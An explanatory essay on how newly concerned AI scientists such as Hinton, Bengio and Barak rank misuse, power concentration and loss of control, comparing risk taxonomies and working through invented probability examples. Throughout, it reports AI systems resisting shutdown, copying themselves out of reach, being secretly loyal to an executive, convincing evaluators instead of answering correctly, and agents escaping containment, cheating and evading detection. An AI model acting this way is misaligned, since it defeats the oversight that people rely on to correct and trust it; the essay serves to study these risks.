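# How newly concerned AI scientists weigh misuse and power concentration against loss of control

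## The scientists, the safety community and the three risks

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm if someone used it to help make a biological weapon, if a government or company used it to gain power that nobody else could check, or if AI systems escaped human control. Researchers have argued for years about which of these risks deserves the most attention. Since about 2023, the debate has also included prominent scientists in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These scientists had built their reputations on making AI work and had not focused on catastrophic risks.

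The AI safety community consists of the researchers and organisations that worked on catastrophic risk from advanced AI before 2023, and those who continue that work. It has usually put loss of control first. Several of the newly concerned scientists mention weapons and concentrated power alongside loss of control, sometimes with more urgency. This difference does not necessarily reflect a different view of how hard AI is to control.

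### Who the newly concerned scientists are

The newly concerned scientists are machine learning and computer science researchers, already known for other work, who began speaking publicly about catastrophic AI risk from about 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the main examples. Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, did fundamental research on backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a neural network (a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells) to reduce its errors. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, helped to develop deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Bengio recounts in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that the two shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun, then at Meta.

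Hinton and Bengio changed their minds quickly. Hinton had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, and Bengio had thought it was decades to centuries away. Hinton told Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator* that he was shocked when a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny. Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures, but within two months he was impressed. By August 2023, he was 90% confident that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, as he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. That March, he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. Hinton left Google in May, and that month both men signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and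 nuclear war. LeCun publicly disagreed.

The newcomers came to AI through technical problems, unlike the safety community, which started with AI's consequences for humanity. Hinton told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that researchers start by asking how to make a computer recognise the things in an image or generate a convincing video, not what will become of humanity. Bengio, who started in 1986, describes most of his career similarly. He was looking for the principles of intelligence, his results seemed far from human abilities, and he gave little thought to whether they could be used for both good and bad.

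The safety community started with a possible catastrophe and reasoned back to what could cause or prevent it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) traces the modern version of this worry to work by Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 and 2014, who argued that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI with the wrong goal would probably try to get it at humanity's expense. The starting question has stayed much the same. Interviewers for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field whether AI could bring about an existential catastrophe (one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), how that would most likely happen, and what the safety community would have done in a world where it had prevented one.

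The line between the two groups is blurred. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, published a book on the danger of losing control, *Human Compatible*, in 2019, and so belongs with the safety community despite his mainstream career. Bengio read that book before publication and understood its argument, but thought the problem belonged to the distant future. He had also helped to draft the Asilomar AI Principles, an early code for AI research, so his concern is only partly new. He now works on safety himself, running LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is honest by design.

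Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is a newcomer in that he took up AI safety in public when Hinton and Bengio did, though he was never as alarmed as they were. *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), posted on the blog Windows on Theory in April of that year, is a write-up of a three-hour lecture from his deep learning course. It lists seven kinds of risk, with loss of control last, after faulty self-driving cars, unfair bail decisions, runaway trading algorithms, concentrated power and misuse, among others. The list is broad, though its order may not be a ranking. Barak looked for help in theoretical computer science, where checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, and where a weak computer can sometimes verify the work of a far stronger one. He has since joined the alignment team at OpenAI.

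### What the terms mean

*Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The typical case is an individual or a small group, such as someone without laboratory training who asks a chatbot for help making a pathogen. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more harm that person can do with AI than with the tools they already had. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to guide, notes that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

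*Power concentration* means a few people, companies or states using AI to gain or keep power that others can no longer check. A ruler might use AI to watch every citizen and pick out opponents before they can organise. This differs from ordinary misuse mainly in who is acting, because a government, unlike a lone poisoner, may write the laws that govern its own actions. The term is less settled than the others. Bengio and colleagues give biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control a section each but have none for concentrated power, although they discuss threats to human autonomy.

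*Loss of control* means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, a system might copy itself to computers its developer cannot reach and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this active form from a passive one, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them. The newcomers and the safety community disagree mostly about the active form.

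*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, which had worked as well during training as learning to collect the coin. Misalignment can also arise when the feedback used in training poorly reflects what people want. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

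The coin agent was misaligned, but nobody lost control of it. Losing control would also require a system to have abilities that could defeat human oversight, a tendency to use them, and an opportunity to do so. Misalignment is the possible cause of loss of control that the safety community has studied most, but a person could also cause it by telling a system to escape.

*Alignment* means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. Some writers use the word more broadly. Bengio and colleagues define it as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. An AI that faithfully helps a dictator is aligned in the narrow sense but badly misaligned if the standard is society's interests. Much confusion about whether alignment "solves" the problem comes from switching between the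 two senses. The narrow sense separates the technical question of whether a system will do what is intended from the political question of whose intentions it follows.

### An aligned system can serve a bad master

In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), also on Windows on Theory, Barak supposes that researchers have solved the technical problem, which he believes is achievable. In this scenario, AI systems follow both the words and the intent of their instructions, even on tasks too complex for people to supervise, and they report truthfully on their reasoning and actions. He then lists what could still go wrong, including an arms race between states, a surveillance state, and upheaval if AI creates more losers than winners in the short term.

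Barak's argument about surveillance starts from the fact that governments have always needed staff to carry out their orders, and staff sometimes refuse. Edward Snowden told the press about mass surveillance by American intelligence. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, treated a 1983 warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. Barak argues that no government would willingly deploy an AI that might disobey in this way. Successful alignment would therefore remove an old check on power if obedient AI replaced the staff.

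One reply is that a properly aligned AI ought to refuse immoral orders. Barak considered this in an earlier post, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), and mostly resisted it. He wants AI to follow a detailed written specification, interpret gaps in it as an ordinary reasonable person would, and fall back on higher values only where the text gives no guidance. He fears a system that reasons from abstract principles to the conclusion that a benevolent AI dictatorship would be best for everyone. He accepts that his approach means there will be no AI Petrov, and he concedes that somebody could write a specification that calls for maximum harm. His colleague Wojciech Zaremba would build in some bias towards human welfare, so that a system would not, for instance, blindly help users harm themselves. That would stop some abuses, but the people who train the system would still decide which orders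 it refuses.

Bengio makes the same distinction about his own work. He is developing Scientist AI, a system that he would train to estimate honestly how likely statements are to be true and that would have no goals of its own. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that his mathematical guarantees cover harm the AI does of its own accord but not bad people using it for bad ends. *Misalignment or misuse?* presents the general problem as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. On its account, AGI threatens catastrophe through its own behaviour if it is misaligned and through the people who direct it if it is aligned.

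### Is alignment easier, or only part of the problem?

A scientist could worry about misuse and concentrated power as much as about loss of control for quite different reasons. The scientist may think alignment is easier than the safety community has supposed, so the other dangers stand out by comparison. Or the scientist may think alignment is as hard as the community has supposed, but that solving it would leave much of the danger in place. The first belief is about technical difficulty, or how hard it is to build very capable AI that stays aligned and under control. The second is about overall difficulty, or how hard it is to avoid catastrophe from every cause, including what people do with aligned AI.

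A ranking of the risks alone doesn't show how likely someone thinks each one is. If, hypothetically, one scientist puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% from loss of control and 10% from misuse, and another puts each at 1%, both rank the two risks equally, but their estimates for loss of control differ by a factor of ten. A member of the safety community who says 10% for loss of control and 1% for misuse ranks the risks differently from the first scientist but gives the same estimate for loss of control. Someone can also rank loss of control first without despairing about alignment. The Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* treated AI systems that set out to defeat all of humanity as a large and real risk, but rejected the view that the world was doomed if powerful AI arrived soon.

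The same person can hold both beliefs. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks concentration of power is probably more likely than loss of control, because he sees a way to avoid loss of control. In the same answer, he said that technical safety is not sufficient. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak judged that alignment was improving, but too slowly for the rising stakes, and called society's lack of preparation the worst news of all. Both views warrant some caution, because Bengio's optimism rests on his own research programme and Barak works for a company that sells AI. Bengio himself says that everyone, including him, wants to feel good about their work, and that this creates bias.

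Habit may also explain why Hinton and Bengio worry about so many risks. Before 2023, Hinton already loathed autonomous weapons and feared AI-written propaganda, but he told Lazarus that he "kind of ignored" the threat of extinction. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio recalls that his earlier warnings were about discrimination and the concentration of expertise, power and capital in a small group. Both men worried about the harms people do with AI before they worried about loss of control, and their long lists of concerns may reflect that history as much as any estimate of how hard alignment is.

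The contrast between the groups also needs testing, because some of the newly concerned scientists put loss of control first. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that when Hinton explained his departure from Google, his main worry was machines that outsmart people and gain control. He mentioned bad actors chiefly as a reason alignment would be harder to achieve.

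The safety community is also divided. One reader who replied to Barak's *six thoughts on ai safety* on LessWrong, a forum where many in that community write, called misuse through a company's own interface "a tiny fraction" of the risk from powerful AI, and cared far more about catching a system scheming against its developers. But the speaker who gave the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* for FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, dwelt on misuse and power concentration, welcoming a world with many AI developers because it avoids concentrating power and warning that people bent on misuse will go to whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

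## Where the risks overlap, and what a ranking measures

A ranking of AI risks depends partly on how a scientist defines each risk. Suppose someone tells an AI system to escape its developer's control, and it does. One scientist may count the resulting disaster as misuse and another as loss of control, so they can rank the two risks differently while expecting the same events. A ranking also depends on what the scientist means by putting a risk first, since the most likely catastrophe may not be the deadliest or the one that most needs work now.

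### Three ways to divide the risks

The risks can be divided by who gains dangerous power. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, names three categories: destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AIs. A small group releasing an engineered virus would belong to the first category, and a government using AI to crush its opponents would belong to the second.

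Bengio grouped these risks differently in slides from 2025. He listed excessive concentration of economic and military power under "slower systemic risks" and reserved the heading "potentially catastrophic events" for large-scale malicious use and loss of control. But he also warned in the same slides that one company and country could use AI to dominate the world. He probably grouped the harms more by how fast he expected them to arrive than by how bad he thought they would be.

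In the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues divide risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use, their term for misuse, includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures or unexpected behaviour of the AI itself, from invented facts to loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread use across society and the economy, and the edition discusses effects on jobs and human autonomy. The 2025 edition also had a section on market concentration. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and drops that section, so the omission is weak evidence of how Bengio and colleagues would rank concentrated power.

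Researchers at Google DeepMind start from the defences. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because stopping a bad person takes different methods from stopping a bad AI. They define four areas:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
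- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented it.

Both papers warn that their categories overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help steal its weights (the trained parameters that make it work), which is both misalignment and misuse. They would use defences against both.

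Power concentration is especially hard to classify because it can happen whether or not anyone plans it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They put power concentration in the systemic group, which they reserve for threats that no single actor intended. But their definition of misuse covers states and corporations that deliberately do harm, so a planned seizure of power would count as misuse. They also cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into any one category.

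### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control can be passive, when people hand over too many decisions, or active, when an AI resists their control. According to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), people might stop supervising AI because they find its decisions too complex or too fast to check, or because they trust it. Competition makes this worse, because a company that insists on human review may fall behind one that does not.

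Active loss of control is intentional if someone designed or told the AI to undermine oversight, and unintentional if the behaviour comes from misalignment. Researchers have focused mostly on the unintentional kind.

The 2026 edition keeps the distinction, but its section on loss of control covers only the active form. A footnote refers readers to the section on human autonomy for scenarios similar to the passive form. DeepMind's scheme divides loss of control further, classifying active loss of control that nobody intended as misalignment, a user's deliberate release of an AI as misuse, and gradual loss of control as a structural risk. A researcher asked for the probability of "loss of control" could therefore give an answer about one of these or all of them.

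The evidence on passive loss of control comes mostly from small-scale studies of how people work with AI. In a randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In a clinical study, after several months of working with AI, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. These results make it plausible that people's supervision of AI weakens as they use it. They don't show that a whole society could become unable to take decisions back from AI, and Bengio and colleagues call effects on that scale highly speculative.

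Definitions also differ on how much control people must lose. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter because it also requires that people have no clear way to regain control. If a company could not shut down one of its models until the next day, the event would arguably meet the European definition but not the Report's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in research on AI or in other safety-critical industries, even though a Californian law already requires developers to report loss of control as a safety incident.

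### Four cases that test the boundaries

The table applies the three schemes to four hard cases. Bengio and colleagues discuss the first and last cases, and Shah and colleagues also discuss the last. The other placements follow from the definitions.

| Case | Bengio's three risks | The 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues | DeepMind's scheme, by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tells an AI to fend for itself | Loss of control, perhaps begun by a weak actor | Loss of control, under malfunctions; also malicious use if the person wants to do harm | Misuse, and then misalignment too |
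| An AI is secretly loyal to one executive | Concentration of power | Malicious use, though no section covers it | Misuse and misalignment if the executive deceives the company; otherwise none |
| An autonomous weapon misidentifies a target | None | Malfunction, if the weapon runs on general-purpose AI | Usually a mistake, sometimes misalignment |
| People gradually hand decisions to AI | None, unless it leaves a few people in charge | Systemic risk | Structural risk |

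In the first case, the AI does what its user wants, at least at first. In the 2025 edition, Bengio explains how one motivated person might give up control of a sufficiently capable system by telling it to resist interference and ignore all later requests. That person need not be malicious. Some AI researchers believe humanity should hand over to superior machines, and the 2026 edition adds that people who grow attached to an AI may want to free it from its restrictions. The Report's heading of malfunctions fits this case badly because nothing has malfunctioned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) avoids this problem by treating loss of control as an outcome that can be accidental or intentional, including when people decide to release highly autonomous systems.

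In *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023), Bengio traced rogue AI to causes ranging from people with genocidal intentions to accidental misalignment. He also pointed out that an autonomous system may set its own goals as steps towards a goal that a person gave it. If someone asks an AI to run a fraud for as long as possible, staying switched on would help it continue the fraud. The person has misused the AI, which may then resist shutdown even though they never asked it to.

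The secretly loyal AI seems to serve everyone but has been covertly trained to favour one executive at the company that built it. Under Bengio's scheme, this is clearly a case of a strong actor gathering power. Under DeepMind's definitions, the classification depends on who counts as the developer. If the executive has deceived the company, the AI is acting against the developer's intent, and the case is both misuse and misalignment. If all the company's leaders are part of the plan, the developer intends the harm, so neither definition applies. The case is not a mistake either, because the AI knows what it is doing, or a structural risk, because somebody intends the harm. Shah and colleagues say their areas are not exhaustive, but the gap still matters because their defences against misuse depend on the developer to keep dangerous abilities away from bad actors, and in this case the developer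 is the bad actor.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI can shift power between people while behaving just as its operators intend, but argues that concentration of power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts that outcome from an AI's secret loyalty must also explain how the AI's influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections, rivals or other means of correction fail.

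Military AI is hard to classify because it involves both deliberate violence and error. Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a bus it has identified as a missile launcher. Shah and colleagues name military applications as one of two settings where a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm, because competition may push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. If smoke hid the bus, the drone made a mistake. But Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned when the fault lies in its training or internal workings, as with biased loan decisions, so a drone that had learned to treat a certain group's vehicles as hostile would be misaligned. Grey and Segerie classify autonomous weapons as misuse because someone chose to deploy them. An error by a state's weapon doesn't clearly fit any of Bengio's three risks unless it starts a wider war. A scientist who lists "military use" as a worry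 could mean any of these, so it would be wrong to count every such answer as fear of malicious people.

The gradual handover of decisions is the borderline case that researchers have discussed most. Kulveit and colleagues named it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose influence over society's main systems through ordinary, incremental adoption of AI, without a sudden takeover or a hostile machine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route, in which AI becomes capable enough for wide use and takes over jobs, and people who can no longer earn a living lose their independence and finally the means to meet their basic needs. The paper describes risks by their features instead of sorting them into categories, and it marks this one as unintentional and driven by many AI systems at once. Most of the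 remedies would therefore have to come after development, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

The outcome described in *Gradual Disempowerment* looks like loss of control, since people can no longer steer events, but the causes look more like a failure of economic and political institutions. If a few owners still direct the AI systems at the end, the outcome is also power concentration. *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions this assumption. It may not hold, because mass unemployment could shrink the markets that pay for AI or provoke voters to restrict it, and either might slow the process before it became irreversible.

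Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system were perfectly aligned with its user's intentions. A scientist who expects it can therefore rank loss of control first and still think that alignment is easy. A scientist who takes loss of control to mean only rogue AI would find it harder to hold both views. Surveys that offer "loss of control" as an option without defining it may group these scientists together.

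### What it means to put a risk first

The weight, or priority, that someone gives a risk can rest on at least five judgements, including how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Bengio reports in the 2025 edition that some experts see loss of control as only modestly likely but think its severity justifies attention. Severity also depends on whether people can recover. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential. Some researchers put preventing an existential catastrophe first even at a low probability, because nobody could learn from it afterwards. Others object to giving so much attention to improbable events while AI is already harming people.

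Urgency can mean how soon the harm might happen or how soon work on it must start. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, whereas developers were already adding safeguards against biological misuse. Misuse was therefore more urgent in the first sense. But Bengio and colleagues also warned that managing loss of control could take substantial preparation, so work on it might need to start just as soon. Rankings by urgency also go out of date quickly. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was calling for continuous monitoring of systems such as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, in case they could power agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own.

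A risk's tractability, meaning how much can be done about it, depends on who is trying to reduce it. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and leave mistakes and structural risks out of their plan for different reasons. They think severe harm from mistakes is much less likely, and that ordinary safety engineering can reduce it further. They describe structural risks as a much bigger category, but one where an AI developer has little power over the institutions and norms involved. They write almost nothing about how to prevent dictatorship or gradual disempowerment, but this does not mean they consider either one unlikely.

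Finally, someone may stress a risk because others neglect it. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article on the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio said that the media and the public pay too little attention to how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians stay in power. He was saying that this risk deserves more attention, which doesn't imply that it is the most probable. Another neglected risk is that someone deliberately releases an AI. Bengio noted in the 2025 edition that researchers had done little work on safeguards against this, though he also found limited evidence about how many people would want to release one.

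### The same beliefs can produce opposite rankings

The table below shows the beliefs of a hypothetical scientist. All the numbers are invented. Expected deaths are the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

| Invented belief | Misuse: an engineered pathogen | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the next 3 years | 5% | 0.01% |
| Chance in the next 20 years | 20% | 1% |
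| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 4 billion |
| Expected deaths over 20 years | 2 million | 40 million |

The scientist ranks misuse first by a factor of 500 on urgency, meaning what could happen within three years, but ranks loss of control first by a factor of 20 on expected deaths. An interviewer who asked only for the "biggest risk" could therefore get either answer.

Tractability can change the order again. Suppose a fixed sum of money could reduce the 20-year chance of the pathogen from 20% to 15%, or the chance of loss of control from 1% to 0.99%. The first would prevent 500,000 expected deaths and the second 400,000. The scientist should then spend the money on misuse, while still believing that loss of control accounts for 20 times as many expected deaths.

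A large change in beliefs about alignment may also leave the ranking unchanged. If the scientist cut their estimate of the chance of loss of control tenfold, to 0.1%, the expected deaths from it would fall to 4 million, still twice the figure for misuse. The order would reverse only below 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000. Precise estimates of such small probabilities are hard to defend, and the result is just as sensitive to the assumed number of deaths. If one pathogen attack in 20 killed a billion people instead of 10 million, expected deaths from misuse would rise from 2 million to about 12 million.

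Counting deaths also leaves out much of what people fear from concentrated power. If the same scientist sees a 10% chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship that kills 100,000 people while taking power, that adds only 10,000 expected deaths. Dictatorship would then rank far behind the other two risks, although billions of people would lose their freedom.

Moving the boundary between misuse and loss of control can reverse their ranking without changing what the scientist expects to happen. Suppose 0.6 percentage points of the 1% chance of loss of control come from people who release an AI on purpose. If the scientist counts those cases as misuse instead, expected deaths from misuse rise to 26 million and those from loss of control fall to 16 million, so misuse now ranks first by expected deaths as well.

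An estimate of the total danger depends less on how the risks are labeled than a ranking does. In his FAQ, Bengio combines two routes to catastrophe in a single formula. If B is the event that someone intentionally tells an AI to do harm, and C is the event that an AI develops harmful goals of its own, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>C</sub>). If each has a 10% chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, the result is 19%. Moving half of C's probability to B, which makes them 15% and 5%, gives 19.25%. The formula assumes the two events are independent, but they may not be, because a person who wants to do harm might give an AI a goal that leads it to develop harmful goals of its own.

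## How Hinton, Bengio and Barak rank the risks

Hinton, Bengio and Barak all worry about weapons, concentrated power and loss of control, but they rank these risks on different grounds. Hinton ranks them mostly by when he expects each to arrive. In April 2026 Bengio compared how likely power concentration and loss of control were, and five months later he was stressing the one he had called less likely. Barak worries most about concentrated power, but he expects that if AI turned out badly, there would be no single cause.

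### Hinton expects misuse sooner but speaks out about takeover

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. That same week, he described a worst case to the BBC in which someone like Vladimir Putin lets robots set their own subgoals, and the robots decide they need more power. The scenario begins as military use and ends as loss of control, so it doesn't clearly support ranking either risk first. At the Collision tech conference in Toronto that June, he listed bias, unemployment, echo chambers, fake news, battle robots and a threat to humanity's existence, which he insisted was not science fiction.

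Hinton ranked the risks most clearly in his speech at the Nobel Prize banquet in December 2024. He began with short-term risks that he wanted governments to address urgently. Authoritarian governments were already using AI for mass surveillance, and criminals were using it for phishing. In the near future, people might use it to create terrible new viruses and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He then turned to the longer-term threat from digital beings more intelligent than people, and called for urgent research on how to stop them from wanting to take control. Hinton sees misuse as the more urgent danger because the harm comes sooner, but he thinks work on control can't wait either, because nobody yet knows how people can stay in control.

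In June 2025, Hinton said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that people misusing AI accounted for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. He said he talked mainly about a later danger, that AI will become very intelligent and decide it doesn't need people, because many listeners doubted that this was a real risk. He chose that emphasis partly because he thought the risk was neglected. Someone who went only by how often he raised takeover could easily conclude that he thought misuse was minor.

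On the same podcast, he argued that robot soldiers would make it easier for a powerful country to invade a weaker one, because the invader would lose machines instead of citizens, whose deaths turn the public against a war. He also feared that one person with a grudge and some knowledge of molecular biology could use AI to make new viruses cheaply. In September 2025, he told the *Financial Times* that an ordinary person with AI's help would soon be able to build a bioweapon, and compared this to anyone in the street being able to make a nuclear bomb.

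Hinton's idea of misuse is therefore wider than the definition limited to individuals and small groups. The lone virus-maker fits that narrow definition, but an army of robots or a surveillance state belongs more naturally with power concentration, because the user is a government. When Hinton calls misuse most of the risk, he is counting both, and his remarks don't show which he would rank first.

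Hinton's best-known estimate is for AI taking control, not for people misusing it. In December 2024, he told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. In April 2025, he gave CBS News the same range for AI taking over, calling it a wild guess. He offered no matching figure for an engineered virus or a war fought by robots, so his estimates don't show whether he thinks a takeover is more or less likely than a catastrophe caused by misuse.

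He kept the same division in later statements. In December 2025, he told CNN that he was probably more worried than he had been two years earlier, because AI had improved faster than he expected, particularly at reasoning and at deceiving people. In Rogelberg's 2026 article, he again separated bad actors who use AI from AI that itself becomes a bad actor. He said that people were already using AI to make fake videos and carry out cyberattacks, and might soon use it to make viruses. In September 2026, he and other experts discussed self-improving AI and rogue systems in CBS News' *AI risks* (2026). CBS chose that subject after a summer of incidents with AI agents (programs that act on their own), so his appearance is weak evidence that he had changed how he ranked the risks.

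Hinton expects misuse to cause serious harm before misalignment does, but it would be misleading to say he wants people to take misuse more seriously.

### Bengio gave power concentration its own place

Bengio initially focused on rogue AI. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a September 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, he sorted harms by whether people intend them and by whose goals conflict. When someone uses AI to launch a bioweapon, that person's goals conflict with society's. When someone's AI system unintentionally discriminates against women, the conflict is between that person and the system. When an AI escapes control, its goals conflict with everyone's. Bengio concentrated on the first and third cases, and especially on AI that carries out harmful goals, whether or not a human gave it those goals.

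He wrote at length about concentrated power in 2023, though it was not one of his three categories. He warned that a few people in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history, and called this a major threat to democracy. He also thought concentrated power would make loss of control more likely, because a dictator has nobody to correct his mistakes and cares most about staying in power, so he is more likely to make reckless decisions about dangerous AI.

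Bengio's proposed defence tried to deal with both problems. Independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies would develop safe AI and share their progress with each other. If one country's democracy collapsed, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue system, the others would have AI of similar strength. But the laboratories' only mission was to protect people from rogue AI, and the rules against domination were meant partly to keep them focused on that mission. The essay's ranking of the risks is closer to the safety community's usual ranking than his later statements are.

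Bengio based his argument for acting on how severe the harm could be. He wrote that even the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe, such as nuclear war, potent bioweapons or human extinction, was unacceptable. Someone who reasons this way can work to prevent all of these catastrophes without first deciding which is the most probable.

By October 2024, Bengio was raising power concentration earlier in his discussion of the risks. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, Bengio (2024) asked who would control AGI's power, to what ends, and whether its concentration could threaten democracy, before asking whether people knew how to control machines smarter than themselves. This order need not be a ranking, since the question of who controls AI arises only if somebody can control it. In the December 2025 essay on AI as a global public good, Bengio counted power concentration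 as one of three categories of catastrophic risk, and he didn't say in his summary which was the worst. His position by then can fairly be described as "misuse and power alongside misalignment".

### What Bengio said in April 2026

Early in 2026, Bengio told the publication Transformer that he really didn't know whether researchers would solve alignment before AI transformed society. He also said that several worries had been only theoretical until the previous year, but that AI systems had since shown early signs of deception and of recognising when they were being tested.

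On 16 April, Bengio said that a small group using AI to build what would eventually become a worldwide dictatorship was "probably even more likely" than loss of control. 80000_Hours (2026) published his remarks the following month in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. He said the regime could watch everyone, shape public opinion, find and kill its opponents, and develop weapons that could destroy countries that disagreed with it. He thought it would be much harder to remove than the fascist governments or the Soviet Union, which had no such technology.

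The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, sounded surprised and asked whether Bengio thought it was more likely now. Bengio replied that he could now see a way to avoid loss of control, then corrected himself to "at least unintended loss of control". Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could still remove its safeguards or tell it to fend for itself, which he considered equally dangerous. He therefore ranks dictatorship above unintended loss of control, but it is less clear where he would rank an AI that somebody releases on purpose.

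In the interview, Bengio compared the likelihood of accidental loss of control only with that of power concentration. He didn't say whether a terrorist with a virus was more or less likely than either. According to a summary that accompanied the published excerpts, he worries that catastrophic misuse and power concentration may both be more likely than accidental loss of control. Anyone who cites the interview as evidence that Bengio puts misuse first is relying on that summary, or on a definition of misuse that includes dictators.

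Bengio thought dictatorship was the likelier catastrophe, but his other remarks that day suggest he was still worried about misalignment. He told 80,000 Hours that current AI systems already pick up goals nobody gave them, and that companies' attempts to patch the problem were a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse was growing. He considered even a 1% chance of something going really badly unacceptable. When Wiblin asked what AI companies should stop doing, Bengio asked them not to use AI they couldn't trust to design the next generation, which he called the craziest and most dangerous bet they were on track to make. That practice could lead to loss of control, and he didn't mention dictatorship in his answer.

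### What changed by September 2026

Over the summer, AI agents from leading companies acted against their instructions in several serious incidents, and Bengio turned to these in his public statements. On 11 September, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had specified. He tried to explain this behaviour and placed it in a longer history of misalignment.

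Four days later, Bengio spoke to the news agency AFP. According to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he regarded autonomous action by AI agents as the central threat. That is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of how he ranks the risks. He was quoted describing agents that can get through cybersecurity barriers and enter any company, and that could persuade people to act in ways that suit the AI but may harm everyone else. He raised the destruction of humanity as an extreme possibility, but said an attack that shut down a banking system would still be very serious.

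This was a clear change of emphasis from April, but probably not a reversal of his ranking. He gave no new probabilities in September and didn't take back what he had said about dictatorship. The agents that misbehaved came from companies using the training methods he had already called untrustworthy in April. His optimism was about a different kind of AI, which his organisation, LawZero, had yet to build at full scale, so the incidents gave him no reason to think his own design would fail. They did make loss of control more urgent, because they showed that existing systems could cause harm before a better design replaced them.

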